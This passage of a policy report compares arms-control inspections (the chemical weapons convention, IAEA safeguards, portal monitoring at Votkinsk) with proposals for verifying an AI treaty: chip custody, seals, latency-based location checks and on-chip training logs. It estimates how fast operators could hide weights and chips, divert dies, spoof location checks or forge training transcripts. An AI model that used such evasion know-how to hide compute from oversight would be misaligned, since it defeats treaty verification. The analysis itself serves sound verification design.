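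Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, only a government can start a challenge inspection of another country. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, repeated in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) that its staff cannot start any investigation, even though he was worried about growing allegations of chemical weapons use.

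| | Special inspection | Complementary access | Challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The IAEA | The IAEA | Another member state |
| Does it imply suspicion? | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Where inspectors can go | Additional places, normally with the state's agreement | Mostly places the state has reported; elsewhere, to take samples | Any place under the state's control |
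| Notice | As soon as possible after consultation | 24 hours, or 2 hours during an inspection | At least 12 hours before the team reaches the country |
| Record | Very rare; North Korea refused | In regular use | No known use |

The nuclear procedure closest to a challenge inspection is the special inspection, because both amount to an accusation. Baker instead equates challenge inspections with complementary access, which also gives inspectors short-notice access to places outside the routine schedule. Baker observes that the IAEA investigates suspect sites much more often under Additional Protocols because the political bar is much lower. That bar is lower partly because complementary access requires no accusation. Its successful record therefore supports giving an AI inspectorate the right to look around declared data centers on its own initiative, but does not show that governments would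 use a right to challenge one another.

### The chemical procedure, hour by hour

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article, a member sends a challenge inspection request to the OPCW's Director-General and its Executive Council, a body of 41 member states. The Council has 12 hours to stop an inspection that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping one takes the votes of three-quarters of all Council members, or 31, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, by contrast, an inspection needs the approval of at least 30 of the 51 members of that treaty's council.

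A request for a challenge inspection must explain the suspicion and the information behind it. It must also identify the site as precisely as possible, ideally with coordinates to the nearest second, or about 30 meters. A challenge inspection can therefore confirm a suspicion about a known site, but someone has to find the site first, usually through intelligence work.

*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, part of the Chemical Weapons Convention's annex on verification, sets the timetable. If the inspected state receives the minimum notice and uses all the time allowed, the inspection of an undeclared site proceeds as follows.

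| Hours after the state learns the location | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12 | Inspectors reach the country |
| 24 | The state must start recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 48 | The state must have brought the inspectors to the edge of the site |
| 120 | The state must let them in |
| 204 | The inspectors must finish, unless the state agrees to an extension |

Much of the delay comes from negotiations over the perimeter, the line around the area to be inspected. The state can propose a different line, as long as it encloses everything inside the one requested. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors arrive at the site, the state's line becomes final. Meanwhile, inspectors can patrol a 50-meter band outside the perimeter, take air and soil samples there, and examine vehicles as they leave. They may not search people who leave or their private cars.

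Declared industrial plants must admit inspectors much sooner. The state must bring inspectors to the perimeter within 24 hours of their arrival in the country, and the briefing may last no more than three hours. The longest delay from notice to entry is about 39 hours, a third of the delay at an undeclared site. An AI treaty that copied this timetable would allow the longest delay at undeclared data centers, whose operators have the most to hide.

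Inside the site, the state and the inspectors negotiate what the inspectors may see, under a system called managed access. The state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers if they have nothing to do with chemical weapons. It must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it hides is unrelated to chemical weapons, for example by lifting part of a cover. It may also ask the inspectors to enter only a sample of buildings, which they choose, instead of all of them.

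When the computers in a chemical plant are covered, inspectors can usually still see the reactors and pipes. In a data center, inspectors need to examine the computers themselves, so an AI treaty could not simply copy the rule that allows computers to be covered. The sampling rule would be more useful. If an operator claims that none of the 1,250 servers in a hall contains AI chips, inspectors could open 30 at random. If a tenth of the servers did contain AI chips, the inspectors would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one of them, without seeing inside the other 1,220 servers.

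### An unused right

No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, though members have accused each other of violations. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention but never requested an inspection, and Cuba accused the United States of violations at the US base in Guantanamo Bay. In 2003 the members asked the staff to stay ready for a challenge inspection and report on their readiness, and the OPCW (2025) was still issuing such reports 22 years later.

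Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) argue in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that states do not use the right to request a challenge inspection when the violator has a great power as its patron. This fits Syria, which Russia protected. It is less convincing for the American accusations against Iran, and it does not fit Cuba's complaint, where the accused was itself a great power. A government may also hesitate because it must reveal some of its intelligence to make a request, and because a search that finds nothing would help the accused.

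Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a chemical weapons program. Inspectors were thought to have overseen the program's elimination by 2016, according to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, but investigations later established that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested a challenge inspection instead of launching airstrikes in April 2018.

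Requesting a challenge inspection might have been a better first step than airstrikes, but the inspection would have covered only the site named in the request. Syria had declared 26 sites, and the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons* reports that more than 100 others may have been involved in its chemical weapons program. In May 2026, inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of chemical munitions that the old government had hidden, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*. By then, that government had fallen, and the new one was cooperating and had handed over more than 100,000 documents.

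### What an operator could hide before inspectors got in

Suppose a state has an undeclared data center with 10,000 AI chips and learns that inspectors are coming. The model is the easiest evidence to remove. At one gigabyte per second, copying 800 gigabytes of weights to a portable drive takes less than 15 minutes, and an employee could carry the drive out, since the chemical weapons rules do not allow inspectors to search people. If the storage is encrypted, deleting the keys makes everything on it unreadable within seconds. Without encryption, overwriting a 10-terabyte drive at two gigabytes per second takes about 83 minutes, and the operator can overwrite all the drives at once. The contents of the chips' working memory are lost when the power goes off.

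Moving the chips takes longer. A common type of server holds eight AI chips and weighs about 130 kilograms, so 10,000 chips fill 1,250 servers weighing about 160 tonnes, or roughly a dozen truckloads. If two workers need half an hour to disconnect and remove a server, which is a guess, 100 workers can clear the hall in 12.5 hours. Newer systems come as liquid-cooled racks of 72 chips that weigh more than a tonne, and crews might move them faster or slower. An inspectorate could measure the time by rehearsing the removal in a real data center.

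The power and cooling equipment is the hardest part of an undeclared data center to hide. The operator of a site with 10,000 chips drawing 14 megawatts can shut it down in minutes, but the transformers, pipes and cooling machines would still be there. Removing them would take cranes and probably weeks.

These estimates can be compared with the two notice periods for complementary access and the longest delay the Chemical Weapons Convention allows at an undeclared site.

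| What the operator wants to hide | After 2 hours | After 24 hours | After 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, data and logs | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| 10,000 chips | 8,400 still there | Gone | Gone |
| 100,000 chips, with the same 100 workers | 98,400 still there | 80,800 still there | 4,000 still there |
| Power and cooling equipment | Still there | Still there | Still there |

The Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable would let the operator of the smaller site remove every chip before anyone had to start recording the trucks that left. The operator of a larger site could also empty it in time by hiring more workers, though a bigger convoy would be harder to conceal. The Additional Protocol's two-hour rule would work much better, but only for an undeclared hall beside a data center that inspectors are already visiting, which is the problem the IAEA had at Tuwaitha.

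Nuclear inspectors can sometimes find evidence even after a delay. In 2003 Iran kept them from taking samples at a workshop called Kalaye Electric for months and renovated the building in the meantime, but the samples still contained particles of enriched uranium. A data center would leave no such residue, so the evidence that survived a delay would mostly be the building and records that other people hold.

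An operator could say that an empty hall with 14 megawatts of cooling is waiting for ordinary servers. Electricity bills could contradict this if they show that the hall used 14 megawatts day and night for two months. Chip manufacturers' delivery records and builders' invoices would also remain after the operator cleared the site. A government that controls these companies could falsify their records, but it would have a harder time controlling former employees. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect interviews and whistleblower programs to be effective and note that they have strong precedent.

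Inspectors could establish from this evidence that someone had run a large data center, but probably not what it had trained. That can be enough if a treaty requires such sites to be declared, but an emptied hall would prove very little if the treaty banned only certain training runs. A treaty could improve inspectors' chances by requiring the host to preserve all records and log all vehicles once it receives notice. It could also treat a missing record as a violation, but inspectors would still have to prove that the record had existed.

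### Looking for chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through the supply chain rather than relying on detecting secret data centers, because the supply chain is narrow, covert sites are hard to detect, and new training methods let many separate data centers work on one model. A violator could divide a run among sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, which would draw only 7 megawatts per site at 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Four such sites could complete about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in sixty days, and a challenge inspection of one would leave the other three running.

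They hope that physical access can often make up for verification technology that does not exist yet. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras in declared data centers immediately if governments let them in. The timing estimates support this hope for cameras that stay on site, which would record the removal of chips, but a visit with a day's notice is a much weaker substitute for the missing technology.

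The IAEA judges whether a state's declaration is complete through a process called state evaluation. Analysts compare what the state reports, what inspectors find, and what the agency learns elsewhere, including from news, scientific papers and other governments. They reach a conclusion about each state roughly once a year. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI counterparts to 24 of the tools used in this process.

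Krawec considers a database of public information the most feasible option. The IAEA's database automatically collects articles, announcements and social media posts, updates twice a day, and ranks items by likely relevance. Analysts then confirm or discard them. A similar database for monitoring AI could include research papers, patents and shipments of computing hardware, and independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Krawec rates the feasibility of voluntary company reports as medium. She rates hardware inventories as low because no international body has the power to demand them.

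Her ratings measure how soon someone could build a tool, not how strong its evidence would be. The database could draw attention to a suspicious building, but the database's operators would have no right to enter it. The IAEA's method depends on comparing independent sources, and an AI version would have little to compare public information with if it lacked inventories and inspections. A yearly conclusion would also come too late for a two-month training run, so analysts monitoring AI would have to work continuously.

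### Who should be able to start an inspection?

Several research teams at an April 2026 workshop run by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre used the Centre's database of arms-control agreements to study how treaties organize inspections. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, counted 99 verification provisions, 13 of which concern challenges. International bodies carry out nine of those 13, but only 21 percent of all 99. In treaties between two states, the parties nearly always inspect each other.

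The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) ranked 31 agreements by the intensity of their verification, using six features that include whether inspections start automatically or on request. Users can change the ranking by adjusting the weight of each feature. Schwab concentrated on triggers, the events that start an inspection, in nuclear, chemical and biological agreements since 1963 that include the United States, Russia or China. This selection is sensible because an AI treaty would need at least some of these countries. But in a database of treaty provisions, a power that inspectors use every week can look the same as one that nobody has ever used. That difference matters a great deal for the chemical convention.

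Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a way to start inspections without an accuser. A monitoring network would collect power-grid data, chip export records and patterns in the use of cloud services, and an anomaly would automatically start an inspection. If the network checked 2,000 sites every month and wrongly flagged one percent of them, it would send inspectors to innocent sites 240 times a year. That is manageable compared with the IAEA's roughly 3,000 verification activities a year, but each visit would require a government to open a site that nobody had accused it of misusing.

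Automatic triggers would deal with the political obstacle that has kept the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge procedure unused, but a site that produces no anomaly would not trigger an inspection. A government could power a hidden data center with its own generators and fill it with smuggled chips, and it might also control the grid data that the network receives. Inspections would also require highly skilled staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

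In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) suggests that the United States and China could create a joint technical body to compare chip records and request access when something looked wrong. He wants a challenge process fast enough to catch a forbidden training run before the developer has finished and copied the model. The Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable allows 8.5 days from notice to the end of an inspection and about another month for the final report. For a sixty-day training run, a government would have to request an inspection within about the first three weeks to have the final report before the run ended. A preliminary report is due within three days of the inspectors' return, so governments would have several more weeks to notice the site if a treaty let them act on preliminary findings.

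## Can tags, seals and chain of custody keep track of AI chips?

A government that could follow every AI chip from the factory to its current owner would have less need to search for hidden data centers, because it would notice when chips disappeared. The United States watched for new Soviet mobile missiles in a similar way, by posting inspectors outside a factory. Arms Control Wonk's *Votkinsk Portal Monitoring Facility* (2009) explains that this was because such missiles are designed to be very hard to find once deployed. Chips are even easier to hide, so there is at least as much reason to count them at the factory. It is less clear whether inspectors could keep track of them afterwards.

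### Serial numbers on missiles

Under START I, every mobile long-range missile had to carry a unique production number. According to the US State Department's *Annex 6 Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*, the inspected country applied the number itself, using its own technology. The rules did not require the number to be hard to copy.

These missiles usually travel in closed canisters, so for each new one the owner put one number on the canister and another on the missile's first stage, and told the other side which numbers belonged together. The owner was not allowed to change either number. Inspectors normally read only the number on the canister, but when the owner took the missile out to destroy it, they could also read the one on the first stage. Anyone who had swapped the missile would therefore have had to forge the second number as well.

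A chip directory could use the same method by recording each chip's number with its server's. The chip's number would also be harder to alter than a canister's. Shavit notes that manufacturers often burn a serial number into the chip, where an inspector can read it both electronically and on the chip itself.

Inspectors would have to trust whoever applied the number. If a Taiwanese factory numbers a chip that a Chinese company later buys, China has had no chance to issue the same number twice. If a Chinese factory makes the chip, a company under the inspected state's control applies the number, as happened with Soviet missiles.

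### Seals on containers

The IAEA's traditional seal is a coin-sized device made of copper and brass. An inspector threads a wire through the closure of a container or door, brings the ends together inside the seal, and snaps on a cap that cannot be reused. The cap and base have unique markings on their inner surfaces. According to the IAEA's *Small device big effect*, the inspector later checks the wire and the container, cuts the wire, and takes the seal back to headquarters for staff to examine. An intact wire indicates that nobody opened the container, and matching markings show that nobody replaced the seal.

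The IAEA verified 27,900 seals in 2021. In 2022 it demonstrated a new aluminum and polycarbonate seal with patterns etched into its parts. Inspectors can check the seal on site with a handheld reader. The agency planned to expand use of the new seal from 2023 and eventually replace all its copper seals.

Seals save inspectors from counting everything again. Baker explains that if the seals and camera recordings show that nobody has touched a store since the last visit, the IAEA can conclude that its earlier count is still right. The IAEA has more than 1,400 cameras around the world, and these need protection too. The newest models have housings that reveal tampering and use three layers of cryptography to protect their data.

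In independent tests, a team led by Roger Johnston at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, defeated all of the more than 200 kinds of seal it examined, usually within minutes and with ordinary tools. Inspectors had used some of these seals for nuclear safeguards. The team also found that small changes to a seal, or better training for the people who check it, often made it much harder to defeat. The longer a seal stays in place, the more time an opponent has to prepare, so it is good practice to replace seals regularly.

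Even a perfect seal can only show whether someone has tampered with equipment. In August 2005, Iranian workers removed IAEA seals from nuclear equipment and resumed work. They removed more at the Natanz enrichment plant in January 2006, and in February the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, as *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises* recounts. Removing the seals gave governments a clear event to respond to, but the seals could not keep the equipment switched off.

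A seal is also useless when nobody can check it. The IAEA (2025) reported that after the attacks on Iran's nuclear installations in June 2025, inspection work there stopped completely. The agency could not have learned anything from an intact seal in one of those plants until an inspector returned.

### Checking a factory from outside its gate

From July 1988, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Ural Mountains, and watched its exits day and night. The INF Treaty gave them the right to do this for up to 13 years, but they could not enter the plant. They began patrolling the plant's 4.7-kilometer perimeter on their first day, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*.

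The factory had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still made the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and traveled in similar canisters and railcars. The clearest difference was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 meters in the SS-20 and 3.07 meters in the SS-25. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the negotiators solved this by letting inspectors use an X-ray machine to measure the missile inside any railcar large and heavy enough to hold a banned one. Eight times a year, inspectors could also choose a canister and have it opened.

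Those eight openings were a modest check by themselves. If the factory had shipped, for illustration, 60 missiles a year and ten had been banned ones, eight random openings would have had a 79 percent chance of finding at least one banned missile. If only one had been banned, the chance would have been 13 percent.

For the first twenty months, inspectors worked without the X-ray machine. Installing the other equipment, including traffic gates, cameras and infrared sensors that measured vehicles, took most of the first year. By January 1990 the X-ray machine was in place, but Soviet officials objected to its safety procedures and to the storage of its data on magnetic tape. In March they sent three railcars carrying missiles out of the American area without letting the inspectors scan them. The inspectors photographed the first railcar and had its canister opened. After the US secretary of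 state protested, both governments sent experts, who spent five days at the factory and agreed on changes. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the machine was in use by the end of the month.

An inspectorate that wanted to put instruments at a chip factory should expect similar disputes. Even after the Soviet Union had accepted the X-ray machine in a treaty and signed detailed procedures for it in December 1989, the two sides needed another three months to begin using it.

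American monitors carried out portal monitoring at Votkinsk under the INF Treaty until its inspections expired in 2001, and under START I from 1995. DTRA's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)* explains that under START I they no longer had an X-ray machine, but they could look inside large vehicles and recorded the number on each missile. They left in December 2009 as START I expired, according to RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009). The Bush administration had agreed to end the monitoring, and Russia rejected American efforts to restore it in the next treaty, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010). Under New START, Russia instead gave 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant so that American satellites could look for it, which the Union of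 Concerned Scientists considers sufficient in combination with the other measures. Satellites can photograph a railcar carrying a missile, but they could not distinguish a van full of chips from any other van.

The small size of chips would also make a gate harder to guard. At the matching Soviet post outside a rocket-motor plant in Utah, 400 to 500 vehicles came and went each week. Inspectors had to measure the cargo only in vehicles large enough to hold the 3.68-meter first stage of a Pershing II missile.

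The silicon in an Nvidia H100 covers about eight square centimeters, so a standard 300-millimeter wafer, the disk on which factories make chips, holds roughly 60 H100 chips. One person can lift a standard carrier of 25 wafers. Seven carriers would fit easily into a van and could hold enough silicon for 10,000 chips, or somewhat fewer after removing defective ones. Inspectors would have to examine every vehicle and large bag, and know which wafers held AI chips and which held phone chips.

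### Following one chip from wafer to resale

Shavit wants the count to begin on the factory production line. Each company that handles a chip or its parts would then be responsible for them until the next company took over. The chain below adds the usual steps of the trade to this proposal.

| Stage | Who holds it | What identifies it | What a missing item would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer | Chip factory | Number on the wafer | The factory cannot account for silicon for about 60 large chips |
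| Die (one bare chip cut from the wafer) | Packaging plant | Its position on the wafer | The plant lost it, or discarded it without a record |
| Packaged chip | Packaging plant, then a distributor | Burned-in serial number | The last recorded holder cannot produce it |
| Server | Server manufacturer | Chip number paired with server number | Somebody removed or exchanged the chip |
| Working chip | Data-center operator | Entry in the directory | The owner lost, hid or secretly sold it |
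| Resold chip | New owner | Updated entry | The buyer cannot produce a chip it accepted |

Shavit assigns responsibility for a missing item to its most recent holder. This would give each company a reason to count a delivery before signing for it, since the company would otherwise be held responsible for someone else's loss. Transport between the factory and the packaging plant needs particular care because packaging happens at more sites than wafer production.

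A missing chip proves only that its last holder cannot account for it. It may have broken or been stolen. Even if the holder sold it secretly, the buyer may be a university that wants it for weather simulations. A pattern of losses would be stronger evidence, particularly if one company lost thousands of working chips.

Early in the chain, a factory could hide working chips by overstating how many are defective. Every factory discards some of the dies (unpackaged chips) it makes, and only its own tests show how many. If a plant makes a million dies and 80 percent work, but it reports that only 75 percent do, it can divert 50,000 good dies and its accounts will still balance. Inspectors could guard against this by counting the rejected dies, testing a sample and watching the plant destroy the rest. Whoever diverted the good dies would also need somewhere to package them and a supply of the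 fast memory that AI chips use, so inspectors could check packaging sites and memory supplies too.

### Baker's measures for factories, transit and destruction

Baker describes several ways inspectors could detect secret production at a declared factory. They could measure output by installing instruments on the chip-making machines or their power supply. They could also compare the factory's purchases with its reported output, since an operator that reports 10,000 wafers but buys material for 12,000 may be hiding production. Monitors would check the exits for undeclared chip shipments and the entrances for unreported machines or parts. Inspectors would also compare the building with its declared floor plan to find hidden rooms.

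Cameras would record the chips throughout their journey by road, and the vehicles would carry GPS devices and have security against theft. Inspectors could later ask to see a random sample of chips at the destination, which would reveal a large diversion even if the cameras had failed. Better protection against theft would also make it harder for a state to blame criminals for missing chips.

An owner might claim to have melted down an old chip but keep it. Baker would have inspectors and unattended cameras check the destruction. As an alternative, he suggests making owners store old chips until they are useless or obsolete. Storage is the weaker safeguard because old chips still work, only more slowly. If new chips are three times as fast, 30,000 stored ones can do the work of 10,000 new ones. Inspectors would have to keep checking the warehouse for years, although IAEA seals and cameras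 already do this well for nuclear material.

Baker counts at least five layers of defense against serious attempts to use many chips at undeclared sites. He thinks some of them, including the instruments on machines, could detect an attempt at least 90 percent of the time. Two such layers would together miss at most one attempt in a hundred if they failed independently. But a government that controls the factory, the trucking company and the suppliers could interfere with several layers at once, so together they would miss more.

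He also argues that similar methods have worked very well in nuclear arms control. That record supports the view that two rivals can keep up portal monitoring for two decades. It is weaker evidence that inspectors could measure a chip factory's output, because the inspectors at Votkinsk counted missiles at the gate and never had to estimate production from instruments inside the plant.

### What a seal would prove about a server

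A seal on a container of plutonium works because nobody can use the plutonium in a bomb without taking it out. But an operator can train a forbidden model on a sealed server without breaking the seal, because the server needs only electricity and a network connection, which it also needs for legitimate work.

For this reason, seals are better suited to chips that should be idle, such as spares in a warehouse, servers awaiting shipment, and old chips awaiting destruction. An unbroken seal there would mean much the same as one on a cask of spent fuel. On a working server, a seal could show that nobody had removed a chip or tampered with the parts that record its activity. Shavit suggests tamper-evident packaging for this purpose. The seal would then protect the recording device, as it does on an IAEA camera, and inspectors would have to rely on the recording for evidence about training.

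The number of seals would also be far larger. If the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents sold by January 2026 were all H100s in servers of eight, sealing every server would take about 1.9 million seals, nearly seventy times as many as the IAEA verified in 2021. Inspectors could check a random sample, but finding a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would still mean sampling about 298,000 chips a year from the stock estimated for the end of 2026. If each of those chips were in a different server, inspectors would have to make more than ten times as many checks as the IAEA does now.

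Repairs would also break seals. If technicians opened 5 percent of the 1.9 million servers each year to replace failed parts, they would break about 94,000 seals. Inspectors could not attend every repair, so the operator would have to film each one and fit a new seal, and the inspectorate would have to decide how far to trust the film. Sealing whole racks of 72 chips would reduce the number of seals to about 208,000, but then each repair would break the seal on all 72 chips.

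### Smuggled chips and location checks

Without a chain of custody, American export controls have not stopped smugglers from bringing AI chips into China. CNAS estimated in 2025 that they had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. An operator who connected 140,000 H100s and got 400 trillion operations per second from each could complete about 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in sixty days, but the smuggled chips are probably spread among many buyers.

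That range is wide because investigators have to infer the number of smuggled chips from court cases, advertisements and trade records. With a working directory, they could count the chips that owners failed to produce. Smuggling also shows that the chain of custody is likely to break at small resellers. A chip factory has a few large customers and a reputation to protect, but a small reseller can close down after one sale, and making the last holder responsible then does little good.

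The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, proposed requiring export-controlled AI chips to have a way to verify their location and exporters to report diverted chips. By December 2025, Nvidia had built optional software for data-center operators that could indicate which country a chip was in. Such software helps honest owners keep an inventory, but smugglers have no reason to install it.

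One way to check a chip's location uses the speed of light. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the computer times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply takes ten milliseconds, the signal traveled at most 1,000 kilometers each way through fiber. The owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive faster than physics allows, so a fast reply shows that the chip is nearby.

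A slow reply proves much less, since the network may be busy. The distances are also coarse for enforcing a border. The area within 1,000 kilometers of Singapore includes parts of Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam, so the system would need several trusted computers near the chips' declared locations. A chip in a data center cut off from the internet, as a military one might be, would not reply at all. The check also locates the secret key rather than the chip, so an owner who managed to copy the key out of the chip could leave the copy at the declared address and move the chip elsewhere.

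Location checks would not show what a chip was computing, but they would still improve on serial numbers alone, because inspectors could learn that a chip had probably moved without visiting it. Inspectors could use the checks to decide where to go, and could first visit chips that had stopped replying.

### Chips already in circulation

A chain of custody that starts at the factory can't cover chips that shipped before the system existed. Since 2023, the stock of such chips has grown to the equivalent of many millions of H100s. None of these chips have the records that Shavit proposed, because governments never set up a directory.

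If governments began tracking every new chip on January 1, 2027, and the total computing power ever sold kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the older chips would make up 38 percent of that total after one year, 15 percent after two and 6 percent after three. Their share would shrink quickly, as Shavit expected, but their total power would fall only as they broke or their owners retired them. Under a treaty with a fixed compute limit, a hidden cluster of older chips would be no less dangerous in 2030 than in 2027.

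Governments could ask owners to register their existing chips, perhaps offering an amnesty to those who had bought smuggled ones. Large cloud companies would probably comply, because they have purchase records and are easy to visit. Inspectors could compare each registration with the manufacturer's sales records and attach new tags or seals to the chips. If a chip had passed through several resellers, the records might end at a company that had closed. The new tag would then show where the chip was on the day of registration, but not where it had been before.

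## Can a chip's own log replace an inspector's sensor?

Tags and seals can help inspectors find an AI chip but not learn what it has been computing, so Shavit proposes that the chip keep a log of its own work. The closest nuclear practice is the IAEA's unattended monitoring, which also produces evidence when no inspector is present. But the IAEA brings its own instruments, while inspectors of AI chips would depend on a recorder built into the chip they are inspecting.

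### Instruments in someone else's plant

A camera in a fuel store takes pictures at intervals of between one second and ten minutes or more, according to the IAEA's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7*, and software picks out the pictures in which something has moved. Detectors record radiation, which the camera cannot see, and if one registers a jump, inspectors can look at the pictures taken at the same time. Around 2016, the agency had about 160 unattended measuring systems, with 700 detectors and sensors, in more than 40 countries.

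Some instruments directly measure the quantity that a rule limits. The online enrichment monitor, which the agency first used at Iran's Natanz plant in January 2016, sits on a pipe that carries uranium gas out of the centrifuges. A gamma-ray detector measures the uranium-235 in the pipe, and pressure and temperature sensors show the total amount of gas. The monitor calculates the enrichment level from these readings, so inspectors don't need the operator's figures.

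The IAEA's instruments spend months in buildings whose owners may have a reason and plenty of time to interfere with them, so the agency starts checking them before installation. It commissioned independent assessments when it bought its current cameras, according to *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)* (2014). It also runs each unattended measuring system at its headquarters for at least 90 days with simulated signals, according to *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*. In the plant, the equipment sits in sealed housings, and the enrichment monitor also has paint that shows tampering.

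An operator could leave the camera untouched and send the recorder old pictures of an undisturbed store. To prevent this, the camera signs its data with a secret key kept inside the housing, so inspectors can check which camera took a picture and when, and whether anyone has changed it. Older analog cameras, which the agency still needs where radiation is high, cannot sign their data. For these cameras, the agency began testing a chip in 2013 that detects changes in the wiring, according to *Use of Specialized Security Techniques to Enhance the Authenticity of Surveillance Data* (2014).

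A properly signed reading can still be wrong, so detectors need to be calibrated by comparing their readings with samples whose contents are known. The IAEA analyzes nuclear material at its laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria, and at partner laboratories, partly to certify these samples. Where nuclear material is hard to reach, the agency often uses two devices with different weaknesses, such as a seal and a camera, to monitor a route through which the material could be removed.

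The IAEA still has to trust other people's work. An article published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, criticizes it for adopting, with very minor changes, seals designed for domestic American use. In *Cybersecurity for Safeguards*, Haddal, DeLand and colleagues point out that the agency's conclusions depend on the integrity of digital equipment. One system for tracking plutonium powder uses 142 neutron detectors owned by the plant's operator, and inspectors rely on extra measures to confirm that the results are genuine.

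### From a frozen chip to a verdict

Shavit's log would work as follows.

1. At every tick of the chip's clock, the firmware has a tiny chance of interrupting the chip. In his main example this happens about once every ten days.
2. The firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies the model weights in its memory to the server's ordinary processor, which puts them in the operator's storage.
3. The firmware calculates a hash of the copy. It keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts. In the second case the chip cannot resume work until the server confirms receipt.
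4. The operator later reports the hashes from its chips, along with hashes of the training transcript that explains each one.
5. If inspectors select the chip, the operator loads the transcript and the stored copy onto a trusted cluster, a group of computers that both sides have approved. A program checks them against the hashes, starts from an earlier saved version of the model, and repeats the training steps that led to the snapshot.
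6. The program compares the result with the snapshot. If they are close enough, the transcript passes.

The interruptions have to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could put harmless weights in memory just before each one. At 32 bytes per hash, a year of snapshots would take up only just over a kilobyte on the chip.

Freezing the chips could be a bigger burden, because the chips in a large training run often have to wait for one another. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days, a snapshot interrupts a run on 10,000 chips about every 86 seconds. If each snapshot takes a second and all the other chips have to wait, the run loses about 1.2 percent of its time, or almost 12 percent on 100,000 chips. Shavit considered having a central server order fewer snapshots, but the operator might then swap the weights before passing on the order.

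The firmware must also find the weights, which different programs store in different parts of memory. Shavit suggests also logging a copy of the program, so that inspectors can later work out where it stored the weights. Chips used only to answer customers' questions are easier to check, because their weights should match those of a finished model the operator has already declared. A snapshot could therefore expose secret training on those chips.

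All of this depends on the operator running the right firmware. The chip would accept only firmware signed by its manufacturer, and the manufacturer would sign only versions that keep the log. The chip might also have to refuse older versions. Shavit cites Nvidia's use of a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its gaming chips. Such a mechanism can fail without an attack on the chip if the manufacturer makes a mistake. In 2021 Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit from one of its products, and had to restore it.

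### Telling a genuine transcript from a forgery

A snapshot contains millions or billions of numbers, and training on different data or with different settings would almost certainly produce different ones, so in principle it identifies the run that produced it. But inspectors cannot read the history of a run from the numbers. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, and it would not give exactly the same result, because small differences in how the hardware calculates gradually add up.

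Hengrui Jia and six co-authors had worked on a related problem in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). They wanted a developer to be able to prove that it had trained a model, for example in a dispute with someone who had stolen it. The developer saves the full set of weights at regular intervals during training. A checker confirms that the starting weights look random, chooses some pairs of neighboring saved versions, and repeats only the training between them. If W is the saved result and W′ the repeated one, the checker accepts the segment when

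‖W − W′‖₂ < ε

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights, calculated by squaring the difference for each weight, adding up the squares and taking the square root. The tolerance, ε, allows for the hardware differences. If ε is too small, honest developers fail the test, and if it is too large, forgery becomes easier.

Repeating only a few segments saves a lot of computing. If a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP has 1,000 segments, repeating twenty of them takes 4 × 10²³ FLOP, which 1,000 chips at 400 trillion operations per second could do in about twelve days. But if only one segment is false, twenty chosen at random would have just a 2 percent chance of including it. A forger might invent a short training history and then jump to the real weights in one segment. Jia and his co-authors therefore concentrated on the segments in which the weights changed most, where such a jump should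 appear.

Other researchers soon found ways to make false transcripts that passed verification. In 2022 all seven researchers who had proposed the original method published further attacks on it with Congyu Fang.

Shavit needs a harder kind of proof, which he calls Proof-of-Training-Transcript. It is harder because an operator hiding a forbidden run knows the entire true history and can alter just the incriminating parts, whereas a thief who wants to claim someone else's model does not know how its owner trained it. Shavit also assumes that the operator might spend more on the forgery than on the original training. A government that wants a forbidden model badly enough may accept doubling the cost.

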